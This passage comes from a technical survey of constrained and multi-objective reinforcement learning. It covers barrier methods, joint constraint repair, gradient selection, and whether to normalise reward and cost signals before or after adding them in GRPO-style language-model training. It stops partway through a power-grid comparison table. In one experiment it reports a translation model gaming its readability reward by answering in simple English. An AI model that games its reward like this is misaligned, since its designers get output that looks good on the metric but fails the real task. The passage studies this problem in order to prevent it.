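The walking-robot method instead builds on Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which adds a logarithmic barrier for each limit to the objective:

J_R + Σ log(d_k − J_k) / t

Here d_k − J_k is the slack in constraint k, and the setting t controls how sharply the barrier rises near the limit. Differentiating the barrier shows that it penalises the gradient of cost k with weight

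1 / ( t (d_k − J_k) )

At t = 100, a slack of 1 gives a weight of 0.01 and a slack of 0.01 gives a weight of 1. The barrier therefore acts like a multiplier that the algorithm recalculates from the current slack at every update. A mixed critic could in principle learn a sum with these weights, but its target would change a lot whenever a cost approached its limit. A single barrier on the total cost would not work, because the total can have plenty of slack when one cost is over its limit and another is far below.

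The logarithm is undefined once a cost exceeds its limit, which is a problem because an untrained policy usually violates several constraints. Kim and colleagues solve it by moving the limit. At update i they use

d_k(i) = max( d_k, J_k + α d_k )

with α = 0.02. If the robot's collision cost is 5 and its true limit is 2, the temporary limit is 5.04. The slack is only 0.04, so the barrier is steep and pushes the cost down. When the cost has fallen to 4.5, the limit is 4.54, and so on until the true limit takes over. (For a cost with a negative limit, such as their foot-clearance cost, this formula would put the temporary limit below the present cost, so an implementation would have to use the absolute value of d_k in the second term.)

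The formula also caps the barrier's weight at 1 / (t α d_k), because the slack is never smaller than α d_k. Raising α from 0.02 to 0.2 cuts this maximum by a factor of ten, as does raising t from 100 to 1,000. In the tests, the two changes had nearly the same effect, with unwanted body velocity settling at 0.44 and 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. With t = 10, the robot met every limit by a wide margin but followed its velocity commands less well.

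With the standard settings, the barrier method met all 11 constraints on seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two. Kim and colleagues also compared it with P3O, which penalises a cost only when it exceeds its limit. P3O's costs ended right at the limit for four of the constraints, while the barrier method kept a margin.

| Cost | Limit | Barrier method | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
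| Joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Unwanted body velocity | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Foot slippage | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Asymmetry of the gait | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The barrier method also achieved a better reward (−0.242 compared with −0.271, where 0 is perfect). In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with a real robot, the three joint costs its sensors could measure were at most 0.007, below their limits of 0.025. Both methods need an advantage for each cost, so the comparison supports using barriers rather than P3O's penalties but doesn't show whether separate estimates work better than combined ones.

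### When no small step meets every limit

Moving the limits is one way to deal with a policy that starts out unsafe. Another is to keep the true limits and look for the step that repairs all the violations together. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, do this in an algorithm called SDAC. (This is Dohyeong Kim. Yunho Kim led the walking-robot study.) SDAC first tries a trust-region update similar to CPO's. If no policy in the trust region satisfies every constraint, it ignores the reward for that update and solves

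minimise ½ gᵀHg subject to g_kᵀg + c_k ≤ 0 for every k

where g is the change in the policy's parameters, g_k is the gradient of constraint k, and H measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The number c_k is the amount by which the constraint exceeds its limit, plus a small safety margin. The solution is the smallest change that, to a linear approximation, brings every violated cost under its limit and keeps the others there. If a violation is too large to repair inside the trust region, the algorithm reduces c_k to the most that one step could achieve. This also stops a constraint from dominating just because its gradient is large.

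As a simplified example, suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and there is no safety margin. The collision gradient is (1, 0) and the collision cost is 0.3 over its limit. The wear gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the wear cost is exactly at its limit.

| Repair | Step | Change in collisions | Change in wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 | +0.18 |
| Sum of the two costs | (−0.15, −0.3) | −0.15 | −0.15 |
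| Both constraints | (−0.3, −0.225) | −0.3 | 0 |

A step that corrects only the collision cost pushes wear over its limit, so the next update would have to reverse some of that increase. A step that corrects the summed cost removes the total excess of 0.3 but splits the reduction between the two costs, which leaves collisions 0.15 over their limit. Only the step that uses both gradients satisfies both limits.

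The researchers tested SDAC on two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, which had to keep their balance, keep their bodies high enough and place their feet at set times. On average, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method to satisfy all three constraints, and it had the highest rewards. Some of this advantage may come from its critics, which also differ from the baselines'. In a narrower test, the researchers changed only the repair step, comparing SDAC's joint repair with fixing one constraint at a time. Joint repair reached the limits sooner and trained more steadily, so it seems to help apart from any effect of the critics.

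The paper proves that repeated repair steps satisfy all the constraints in finite time, but the proof assumes each cost is convex in the policy's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. The computation also grows with the square of the number of constraints, so ten constraints need about 11 times as much computation as three.

Estimating each cost separately also lets SDAC limit the risk of each one. Its critics predict the whole distribution of a future cost, so a limit can apply to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (about 1.27 at the cautious setting used in its single-constraint tests). A critic that predicts only the average weighted cost can't enforce such a limit. Predicting the distribution of the weighted sum wouldn't be enough either, because its standard deviation also depends on how the costs vary together, so you can't work out each cost's standard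 deviation from it. But the tests with several constraints used ordinary averages, so they don't show how well separate risk limits work in combination.

### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Yao and colleagues keep the Lagrangian multipliers but change how the cost gradients enter the update. They compare the directions of two cost gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two constraints count as redundant if the similarity of their gradients is above a chosen threshold, and as conflicting if it is below a negative threshold. For a car drifting towards traffic in the next lane, keeping to the lane and avoiding a collision may be redundant, while a minimum speed may conflict with both. The labels depend on the current policy, so they can change during training.

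The method, called GradS, works as follows at each update:

1. Put the constraints in random order, with each gradient multiplied by its λ_k, and keep the first.
2. Go through the others and keep each one that is neither redundant nor in conflict with any gradient already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random and multiply it by the fraction of constraints that were kept.

This update needs each cost's gradient separately, because the sum of the gradients doesn't show how they relate. A sum near zero could mean that none of the costs changes much with the policy, or that two large gradients cancel.

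The experiments added maximum-speed and minimum-speed costs to tasks that already penalised crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle. The baselines used the sum of all the weighted cost gradients, one random constraint at a time, or only the most violated constraint. For the three circling tasks with all three costs, the table shows the average reward over four base algorithms, followed by the worst cost divided by its limit, where a value above 1 is a violation.

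| Method | Ball | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradS | 293 / 0.77 | 197 / 0.72 | 551 / 1.01 |
| Sum of all gradients | 164 / 1.68 | 22 / 2.94 | 312 / 1.75 |
| One at random | 504 / 2.92 | 213 / 1.44 | 633 / 3.06 |
| Most violated | 99 / 1.81 | 5 / 2.73 | 314 / 1.70 |

GradS was the only method that came close to the limits on all three tasks, and it earned much more reward than the plain sum. With only two costs, the plain sum had slightly lower costs than GradS for the ball and the drone, and the main benefit of GradS was extra reward.

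The reason GradS works is less obvious. Suppose every pair among three constraints is redundant or conflicting. GradS then keeps only the gradient that comes first in the random order and scales it by one third. Averaged over the random orders, the update has the same direction as the plain sum of the gradients but is one ninth as large. In this extreme case, the method only makes the penalty weaker and more random. Yao and colleagues say that the randomness helps the agent explore and escape poor local solutions, which is plausible. But the weaker penalty could also explain some of the extra reward, at least until the multipliers grow to compensate, and none of the three baselines tests this by simply shrinking the sum.

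The paper also acknowledges that redundant and conflicting constraints are not a problem in principle, because averaging their gradients should still lead to the optimal policy. This agrees with the argument that an exact Lagrangian update needs only the weighted sum. GradS addresses problems that arise in practical training, but its convergence bound includes an error term that grows with the number of constraints it leaves out. All the baselines also have access to separate cost gradients, so the results don't directly test replacing separate critics with a pooled or mixed one.

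### Several objectives as well as several costs

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMOGA, which extends the approach of SDAC to agents with more than one objective. The paper's example is a robot that should be both fast and economical while keeping its balance. The user sets a preference ω_i for each objective, and the preferences add up to 1. For each objective i, the algorithm computes e_i, the largest gain that a step of permitted size could bring if i were the only objective. It then finds the smallest step that improves every objective i by at least ω_i e_i and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. If this step is larger than permitted, the algorithm shortens it. If the current policy already violates a limit, the algorithm ignores the objectives for that update and tries to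 bring the costs back within their limits.

Adding the objectives up can make one of them worse when another has a large gradient. Suppose the speed gradient is (10, 0) and the economy gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), with equal preferences, no binding cost limits and H again the identity matrix. The weighted sum is (4.7, 0.4). A step of length ε in that direction increases speed by almost as much as possible but makes economy worse by 0.53ε. CoMOGA's step is in the direction (0.5, 1). When shortened to length ε, it improves each objective by about 45% of what a step of the same length could achieve for that objective alone.

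The method prevents conflicts between objectives, but not between costs. One cost may rise while another falls, as long as both stay under their limits. This seems right for constraints, since a cost well under its limit doesn't need to fall further.

In tests with walking robots and navigation tasks, CoMOGA satisfied all the constraints and offered the best overall range of trade-offs between objectives, measured by the volume of outcomes that its policies match or beat. Replacing its handling of costs with Lagrangian multipliers made the costs unstable. A version that kept its handling of costs but added the objectives together still satisfied the constraints, but offered a smaller range of trade-offs. These results suggest that the separate cost gradients account for the stability and the separate objective gradients for the better trade-offs. However, a method that never lets an objective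 get worse may find only a narrow part of the available trade-offs.

The extra computation took about 15% of the update time for a four-legged robot with two objectives and three constraints. Of the 9.9 seconds per update, calculating the gradients took 0.19 seconds, the operations involving H took 1.3 seconds and solving for the step took 0.014 seconds. This computation grows with the square of the number of objectives and constraints, as in SDAC, but from a low starting point.

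### Limits that can change after training

In all of these methods, the designer sets the limits before training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (March 2026), the offline method that tracks a remaining budget for each cost, makes it possible to change them afterwards. For each cost k, its critic Q*_k(s, a) predicts the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after action a, whereas the critics discussed so far predict the cost of the current policy. The agent may take the action only if Q*_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k for every cost, where δ_k is the remaining budget.

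Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between three routes.

| Route | Lowest possible collision cost | Lowest possible wear |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2.4 | 3 |
| Main aisle | 1.5 | 4 |
| Outer aisle | 0.5 | 8 |

With separate budgets of 2 and 10, the robot may use the main aisle or the outer aisle. A pooled budget of 12 would also allow the shortcut. If the warehouse later cuts the separate collision budget to 1, the robot may use only the outer aisle. Neither the critics nor the policy needs retraining after this change. The critics estimate the lowest achievable cost, which doesn't depend on the budget, the reward or any multiplier. The policy takes the remaining budgets as inputs, and training pairs each recorded step with randomly chosen budgets.

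A mixed critic can't replace these critics, however accurate it is. The linearity relation holds only when all the values are for the same policy, but each of these critics estimates the cost of whichever policy is best for its own cost. The lowest achievable weighted sum is therefore usually higher than the weighted sum of the lowest achievable costs, and neither cost's minimum can be computed from it.

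The budget changes as the agent acts. In a deterministic environment, the agent subtracts the cost of each step and divides by γ to allow for discounting. Where outcomes are random, this could leave it with no permitted action after bad luck, so the method uses

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ

where V*(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the next state. If the robot has a budget of 2 and takes the main aisle, it has 0.5 to spare. Should it then meet an unexpected crowd that raises the lowest achievable collision cost to 1.8, its new budget is about 2.3. Lucky outcomes reduce the budget in the same way, and the paper proves that the limit still holds on average.

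On a benchmark of 38 tasks, the method kept its average cost within the limit on every task and beat all the compared methods on 16. Each average covers three different limits. In a ship-navigation task based on about two years of traffic in the Singapore Strait, the method reached the destination in 88% of cases, compared with 73% for the next best method. It came too close to another vessel in 26% of cases, slightly less often than the human captains (30%) but more often than the other learned policies.

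These experiments used one cost per task, so they could not reveal a weakness in extending the method to several costs. With one cost, the safest action is always permitted if the agent has enough budget, but with several, the safest action for one cost may exceed the budget for another. If the robot's budgets are 1 for collisions and 5 for wear, the outer aisle meets the first and the main aisle meets the second, but no route meets both. A designer who uses the method with several costs therefore needs a rule for choosing an action when none is permitted.

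## Normalising the signals before or after adding them

Most training code rescales advantages before updating the policy, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The learning rate then has about the same effect whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000, and the updates keep a steady size as the policy improves. With several signals, the code can either add the weighted signals and then rescale the total, or rescale each signal and then add them. The two orders can lead to different policies.

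Normalising the signals before adding them requires a separate advantage for each signal. A mixed critic provides only the total, so a designer using one must add the signals before normalising.

### Comparing answers in a group

Most evidence about the order comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

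A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ_R

Here R̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ_R is their standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers to a maths problem are correct and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. GRPO avoids training a second large network, but it doesn't identify which part of an answer earned the reward, because every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage.

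To add costs, the simplest method computes one weighted total for each answer and standardises that:

S_i = λ_R R_i − Σ λ_k C_k,i

A_i = (S_i − S̄) / σ_S

To see how much each signal counts, let Z_k,i be the standardised cost, so that C_k,i − C̄_k = σ_k Z_k,i, and define Z_R,i in the same way. Substituting gives

A_i = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R,i − Σ (λ_k σ_k / σ_S) Z_k,i

The effective weight on standardised cost k is therefore λ_k σ_k / σ_S. If the code normalises first, the weight is simply λ_k.

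Suppose the reward has a spread of 1 and a rare cost has a spread of 0.1, which is roughly the spread of a cost that is 1 for 1% of answers and 0 for the rest. The two are uncorrelated and both have a weight of 0.5. The spread of the total is

σ_S = √(0.5² × 1² + 0.5² × 0.1²) = 0.502

| Order | Effective weight on reward | Effective weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
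| Normalise, then add | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding first makes the reward count ten times as much as the cost. Whether this is a distortion depends on which signals the weights are meant to apply to. In the original Lagrangian they apply to the raw signals, and adding first preserves the ratio of those weights within each group. Normalising first applies the ratio to the standardised signals instead, which here amounts to making the penalty for a violation ten times larger.

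### Evidence from fixed weights

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for rewards with equal weights. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, adding the rewards before normalising gives reward i a correlation of σ_i / σ_S with the combined advantage. Normalising first gives each of K rewards a correlation of 1/√K, whatever their spreads. Multiplying a reward by ten then changes nothing, so the designer doesn't have to match the scales by hand.

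Their translation experiment shows how adding first can fail. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, learned to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Adding first raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English. Normalising first gave a readability of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred these translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for adding first.

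A second experiment is less convincing. The agent chose among 50 actions, and three rewards measured each action's value with noise that had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The agent found good actions faster when it normalised the rewards before adding them. But the reward with the largest spread was also the least accurate, so any method that reduced its influence would have helped.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend normalising first for a different reason. Adding first can hide differences between answers. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, adding first gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Normalising first doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both. GDPO then standardises the combined advantages again over the whole batch,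 which keeps their size steady as the number of rewards grows.

The researchers also tested a third option, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by any measure of spread. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
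|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Add, without dividing | 29.26% | 0% |
| Normalise, then add | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without any division, the model never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward covers a range six times as wide as the format reward's. Normalising before adding was best on both measures, but only modestly better than ordinary GRPO.

On a set of hard competition problems, the model was 29.4% accurate when the signals were normalised before being added, and 23.1% accurate when they were added first. The share of overlong answers was 6.5% with normalising first and 10.8% with adding first. Before this training, the model was 29.8% accurate, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. Normalising first therefore shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while adding first lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points.

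Giving signals equal influence doesn't guarantee the priorities a designer wants. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because length was much easier to improve than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. This raised a larger model's accuracy on the same problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

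Training software has adopted the idea quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes normalising rewards before adding them as a setting in TRL, a popular library for training language models, and calls it essential when the rewards have very different scales.

### When the weights are learned multipliers

A learned multiplier can correct a constant difference in scale. If a cost has a tenth of the reward's spread and the agent keeps breaking the limit, the multiplier rises until the cost has enough weight to enforce the limit. This weakens the case for normalising first in constrained problems but doesn't remove it, because spreads change from group to group while each cost's multiplier is the same for every group.

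The problem is easiest to see when only one signal varies. Suppose eight attempts at a navigation task all reach the goal and receive a reward of 1, and four of them touch lava and incur a cost of 1. With weights of 0.99 on the reward and 0.01 on the cost, the totals are 0.99 for the clean attempts and 0.98 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Standardising these totals gives advantages of 1 and −1, as it would if the weight on lava were 0.5. If the code normalises each signal before weighting and adding them, the advantages are 0.01 and −0.01, so the multiplier still controls the size of the update.

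*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a multiplier changes. Its method, Constrained GRPO, normalises first and then weights the reward and costs by λ_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_m), a softmax that makes the weights add up to 1. The algorithm adjusts the numbers z_j.

For a fixed group of answers, let N_k be the raw policy gradient of cost k, which is the group average of (C_k,i − C̄_k) times the gradient of answer i's log-probability. N_R is the same for the reward. Adding first gives the policy update

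g = D / σ_S, where D = λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k

The paper's sensitivity theorem states that

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k ( ∂g/∂λ_k − Σ λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j )

where the sum covers the reward and every cost, and

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k / σ_S + D Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S³

The first term in the last line is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost k. The second arises because λ_k also changes the shared denominator σ_S. Normalising first leaves only −N_k / σ_k. (With adding first, the sum in the theorem is always zero, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes D and σ_S equally and leaves g as it was.)

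Suppose a reward and a cost are uncorrelated, each with a spread of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Adding them before normalising gives each an effective weight of 0.71. If the cost's weight rises to 2, with no softmax, the effective weights become 0.24 for the reward and 0.97 for the cost. The cost now counts four times as much as the reward, as intended, but its own effective weight has risen by only 37%. Most of the change comes from the fall in the reward's effective weight.

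Girgis and colleagues write that changing one multiplier also alters the relative weighting of the other signals. This isn't quite right within one group, because the second term points along D and so shrinks or stretches the whole update. It can be true over a batch, because each group has its own σ_S and a higher multiplier reduces the influence of some groups more than others.

### Constrained GRPO in three settings

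The first experiment uses a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent must reach a random goal. Lava covers 20% of the squares. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge per step, and the agent can recharge by standing still. One cost counts contact with lava and the other counts a charge below 10%, each with a limit of 0.01. Training used 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

Adding the signals before normalising them drove both costs almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Normalising first let the costs rise towards their limits, and training was more stable across seeds. Adding first was therefore safer here, but it earned less reward because it kept the costs lower than the designer had required.

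A test with fixed weights shows the same problem more directly. When the signals were added before normalising, a lava weight of only 0.01 almost eliminated contact with lava. When they were normalised first, contact fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agent reached the goal more often. The paper attributes the difference to adding first, which made the effective weights larger and noisier than the chosen ones. Groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails probably contribute a lot to this, since the reward doesn't vary in them.

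The second experiment trains a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The main objective combines progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. Three constraints require the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. The researchers first trained the model on human driving, then used about 11,000 further scenes for reinforcement learning, with 16 plans per group.

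They also tested fixed weights and PPO-Lagrangian, which combines Lagrange multipliers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that normally uses a critic and limits how far each update moves the policy. The first three columns of results cover 450 real scenes. A scene's overall score is 0 if the car breaks a safety rule.

| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
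|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, add first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalise first | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Hand-tuned weights, add first | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Hand-tuned weights, normalise first | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, add first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
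| Learned multipliers, normalise first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising first had the higher overall score in all three pairs. With learned multipliers, the car left the drivable area in 7.2% of real scenes when the signals were normalised first, down from 11.3%, but it also made less progress. Both versions still fell well short of the 99% target for the drivable area. Learning the multipliers mattered more than the order, raising the overall score on real scenes by at least 0.15 with either order. The table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

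The training curves support this explanation. When the signals were added first, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main objective fell almost to zero, yet progress kept increasing for much of training and the constraint stayed below its target. This looks like the lava example in reverse. When all 16 plans stay on the road, only the main objective varies, so standardising restores it to full strength. When the signals were normalised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more common, and the collision multiplier rose sharply in response.

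The third experiment uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward favours short answers, and constraints require correct answers, the right format and a valid integer. The correctness target was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the model's size, and the other two targets were 99%. The table shows the share of correct answers, followed by the average length.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
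|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% / 347 | 64.2% / 753 | 89.1% / 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9% / 297 | 77.0% / 330 | 76.8% / 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, add first | 64.0% / 247 | 75.1% / 335 | 73.1% / 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalise first | 71.2% / 293 | 80.2% / 350 | 88.7% / 257 |

Normalising first gave 5 to 16 percentage points more correct answers than adding first, but the answers were longer. GDPO also normalises first but has no correctness target, and its largest model produced shorter but less accurate answers. All the constrained runs met their targets on the training problems, but none met the correctness target on the test problems. The paper calls the shift from training to test problems small, although the three-billion-parameter model fell almost ten points short of the target.

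These results are about separating signals and don't show whether separate critics are better than a combined one. Neither version of Constrained GRPO has a critic. PPO-Lagrangian has one, and in the driving experiment its value network had a separate output for the reward and each constraint, but the researchers didn't test a version with a combined critic.

### What normalising first changes

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. The size of the change depends on how much the spreads vary. If every group had the same spreads, the multipliers could compensate for them and the method would solve the original problem, but they can't compensate for spreads that differ between prompts.

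Suppose a cost is 1 when an answer breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a violation on a given prompt. The standard deviation of the cost is then √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The update is therefore gradient descent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, although the constraint is on the average of p.

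| Policy | Violations on prompt 1 | Violations on prompt 2 | Average of p | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 0% | 22% | 11% | 0.49 |

Policy B breaks the rule more often, but the normalised update favours it. The multiplier still responds to the true average, so the agent can meet its limit but may give up more reward than necessary. Adding the signals first has a similar problem because σ_S also differs between groups. One remedy would be to divide each signal by its spread over the whole batch, which gives every prompt the same scale.

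Normalising first also magnifies rare costs. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is √15, or about 3.9. That may be welcome when the violation is real, but if a faulty classifier flagged a harmless answer, the update pushes hard against it. With graded costs, even a trivial difference in wear between two routes produces an advantage as large as a serious difference would. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language-model agents, proves that the lowest possible variance of the GRPO gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so reducing the reward's standard deviation to a tenth makes this minimum 100 times higher.

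Putting a floor under the denominator limits the problem. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) divides by the spread of the returns or a small multiple of their average size, whichever is larger. Its controller for a hybrid vehicle must finish a 3,605-step drive with the battery near a target charge. The method uses both orders, subtracting Lagrangian penalties from the reward before normalising and further penalties for missing the target afterwards, so the later penalties keep their full size however widely the returns vary. The controller sustained the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to the order.

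If every answer in a group has the same cost, that cost contributes nothing to the update. With a violation rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no violation at all. It is more worrying when all 16 answers break the rule, because the multiplier rises but the advantage it multiplies is zero. The code also has to avoid dividing zero by zero when it standardises the costs. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the standardised value to zero in this case. Adding the signals before normalising them doesn't help, because subtracting the group's mean removes a constant cost in either order. The cost can affect the update only if the answers vary enough to have different costs.

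Another weakness, noted by Wang and colleagues, is that a nearly perfect objective keeps a large influence whenever its rewards still vary within a group. Their method multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the objective's average score as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the reduction. It beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematical comparisons. A Lagrangian method already reduces the weight on a constraint that has slack relative to its limit. Using the limit is safer for a constraint, because a rule that the model follows 98% of the time still needs attention if the target is 99%.

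Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *CorrGRPO* for adding the signals first but changing the denominator. They keep the centred total, which preserves the weights on the raw signals, and divide it by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the signals, including each signal's correlation of 1 with itself. In the lava example only one signal varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are 0.005 and −0.005. The small weight stays small, as it does when the signals are normalised first. This suggests that the main fault of ordinary GRPO is its denominator and that adding the signals first is not a problem in itself.

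In tests on code generation with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every model size.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO had almost no advantage over GRPO at the three smaller sizes, so normalising first doesn't always help. But the tests used fixed weights. With constraints, CorrGRPO's formula could produce very large advantages. If the only answer that earns the reward is also the only one that breaks the rule, the reward and the negative cost have a correlation of −1. The denominator then falls almost to zero, so a designer would need to set a minimum value for it here too.

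### Value estimates in constrained RLHF

Before GRPO became common, constrained training of language models used separate value estimates. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, first released in 2023, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set a separate threshold for each of several reward models, whereas Safe RLHF, from the same year, had a single cost. They wanted to keep training from increasing a reward past the point where higher scores no longer mean better text. They also objected that a fixed combination of reward models loses information about each one, so the agent can't identify which of them caused a change in reward.

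They tested this by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers trained on each reward alone to see where other measures of quality began to fall, then fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of thresholds. In the constrained runs, the main objective was to stay close to the original model, and the two rewards had to reach their thresholds.

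The algorithm learns a value function for the main objective and for each reward model, and computes a GAE advantage from each. For N reward models it then combines them as

A = (N − Σ s(μ_i)) A_0 + Σ s(μ_i) A_i

where A_0 is the advantage for the main objective, μ_i is the multiplier for reward i, and s is a function that keeps each weight between 0 and 1. A version that holds each reward exactly at its threshold allows weights between −1 and 1, so it can also push a reward down. The formula combines the advantages without standardising each one first. The paper notes that the combined value is subject to target drift, which the separate value functions avoid. Early value estimates were too inaccurate to show whether a threshold had been met, so the researchers measured the constraints with observed rewards instead.

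Two of the constrained methods scored better on the evaluation measures than PPO with fixed weights, although the researchers had picked the fixed weights from ten trial runs. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Every constrained version had separate value functions, so the gains can't be attributed to those functions.

Later work has kept the thresholds more consistently than the separate value functions. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with only one learned reward model, which leaves a single constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each constrained objective its own threshold. It also addresses a gap that Moskovitz and colleagues had pointed out, which is that alternating updates may make the policy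 and multipliers converge only on average while the final policy keeps oscillating. Constrained GRPO also keeps a threshold for each constraint but replaces the value functions with comparisons between answers.

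## Head-to-head tests of separate and combined critics

Neither the Constrained GRPO experiments nor the ten-constraint experiment on walking robots compares separate critics with a combined one. A direct test would train one algorithm twice on the same problem, once with a critic for each cost and once with a single critic for the combined cost, keeping the limits, multiplier rule, normalisation and network size the same. Only a few published experiments come close, and most of them also change something else.

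### One cost critic or three on a power grid

The closest test is in Huang and colleagues' study of community batteries. A controller charges and discharges large shared batteries in a network with a lot of rooftop solar and overnight car charging. The solar panels tend to push voltages too high by day, and the cars pull them too low at night. The controller acts every five minutes and trains for 2,000 simulated days. The smaller test grid has 33 buses and four batteries, and the larger has 69 buses and nine batteries.

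The comparison version replaces the study's three cost critics with one and keeps the same state encoder, policy network, multiplier update, and training and testing procedure. Each critic is a network of about 27,000 parameters that takes an 80-number summary of the grid as input. The single-critic version therefore has about 54,000 fewer parameters out of 470,000, a difference that is probably too small to matter much.

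The table shows results from five runs with 100 test episodes. The size of voltage violations is the average distance outside the permitted band per bus and time step, as a fraction of nominal voltage. The number of violations is also per bus and time step, so 0.58 × 10⁻² means that 0.58% of readings were outside the band.

| Grid and version | Size of voltage violations (×10⁻³) | Number of voltage violations (×10⁻²) | Line overload (×10⁻³) | Operating cost (Australian dollars per day) |
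|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses, one cost critic | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.07 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 1,408.6 ± 41.5 |
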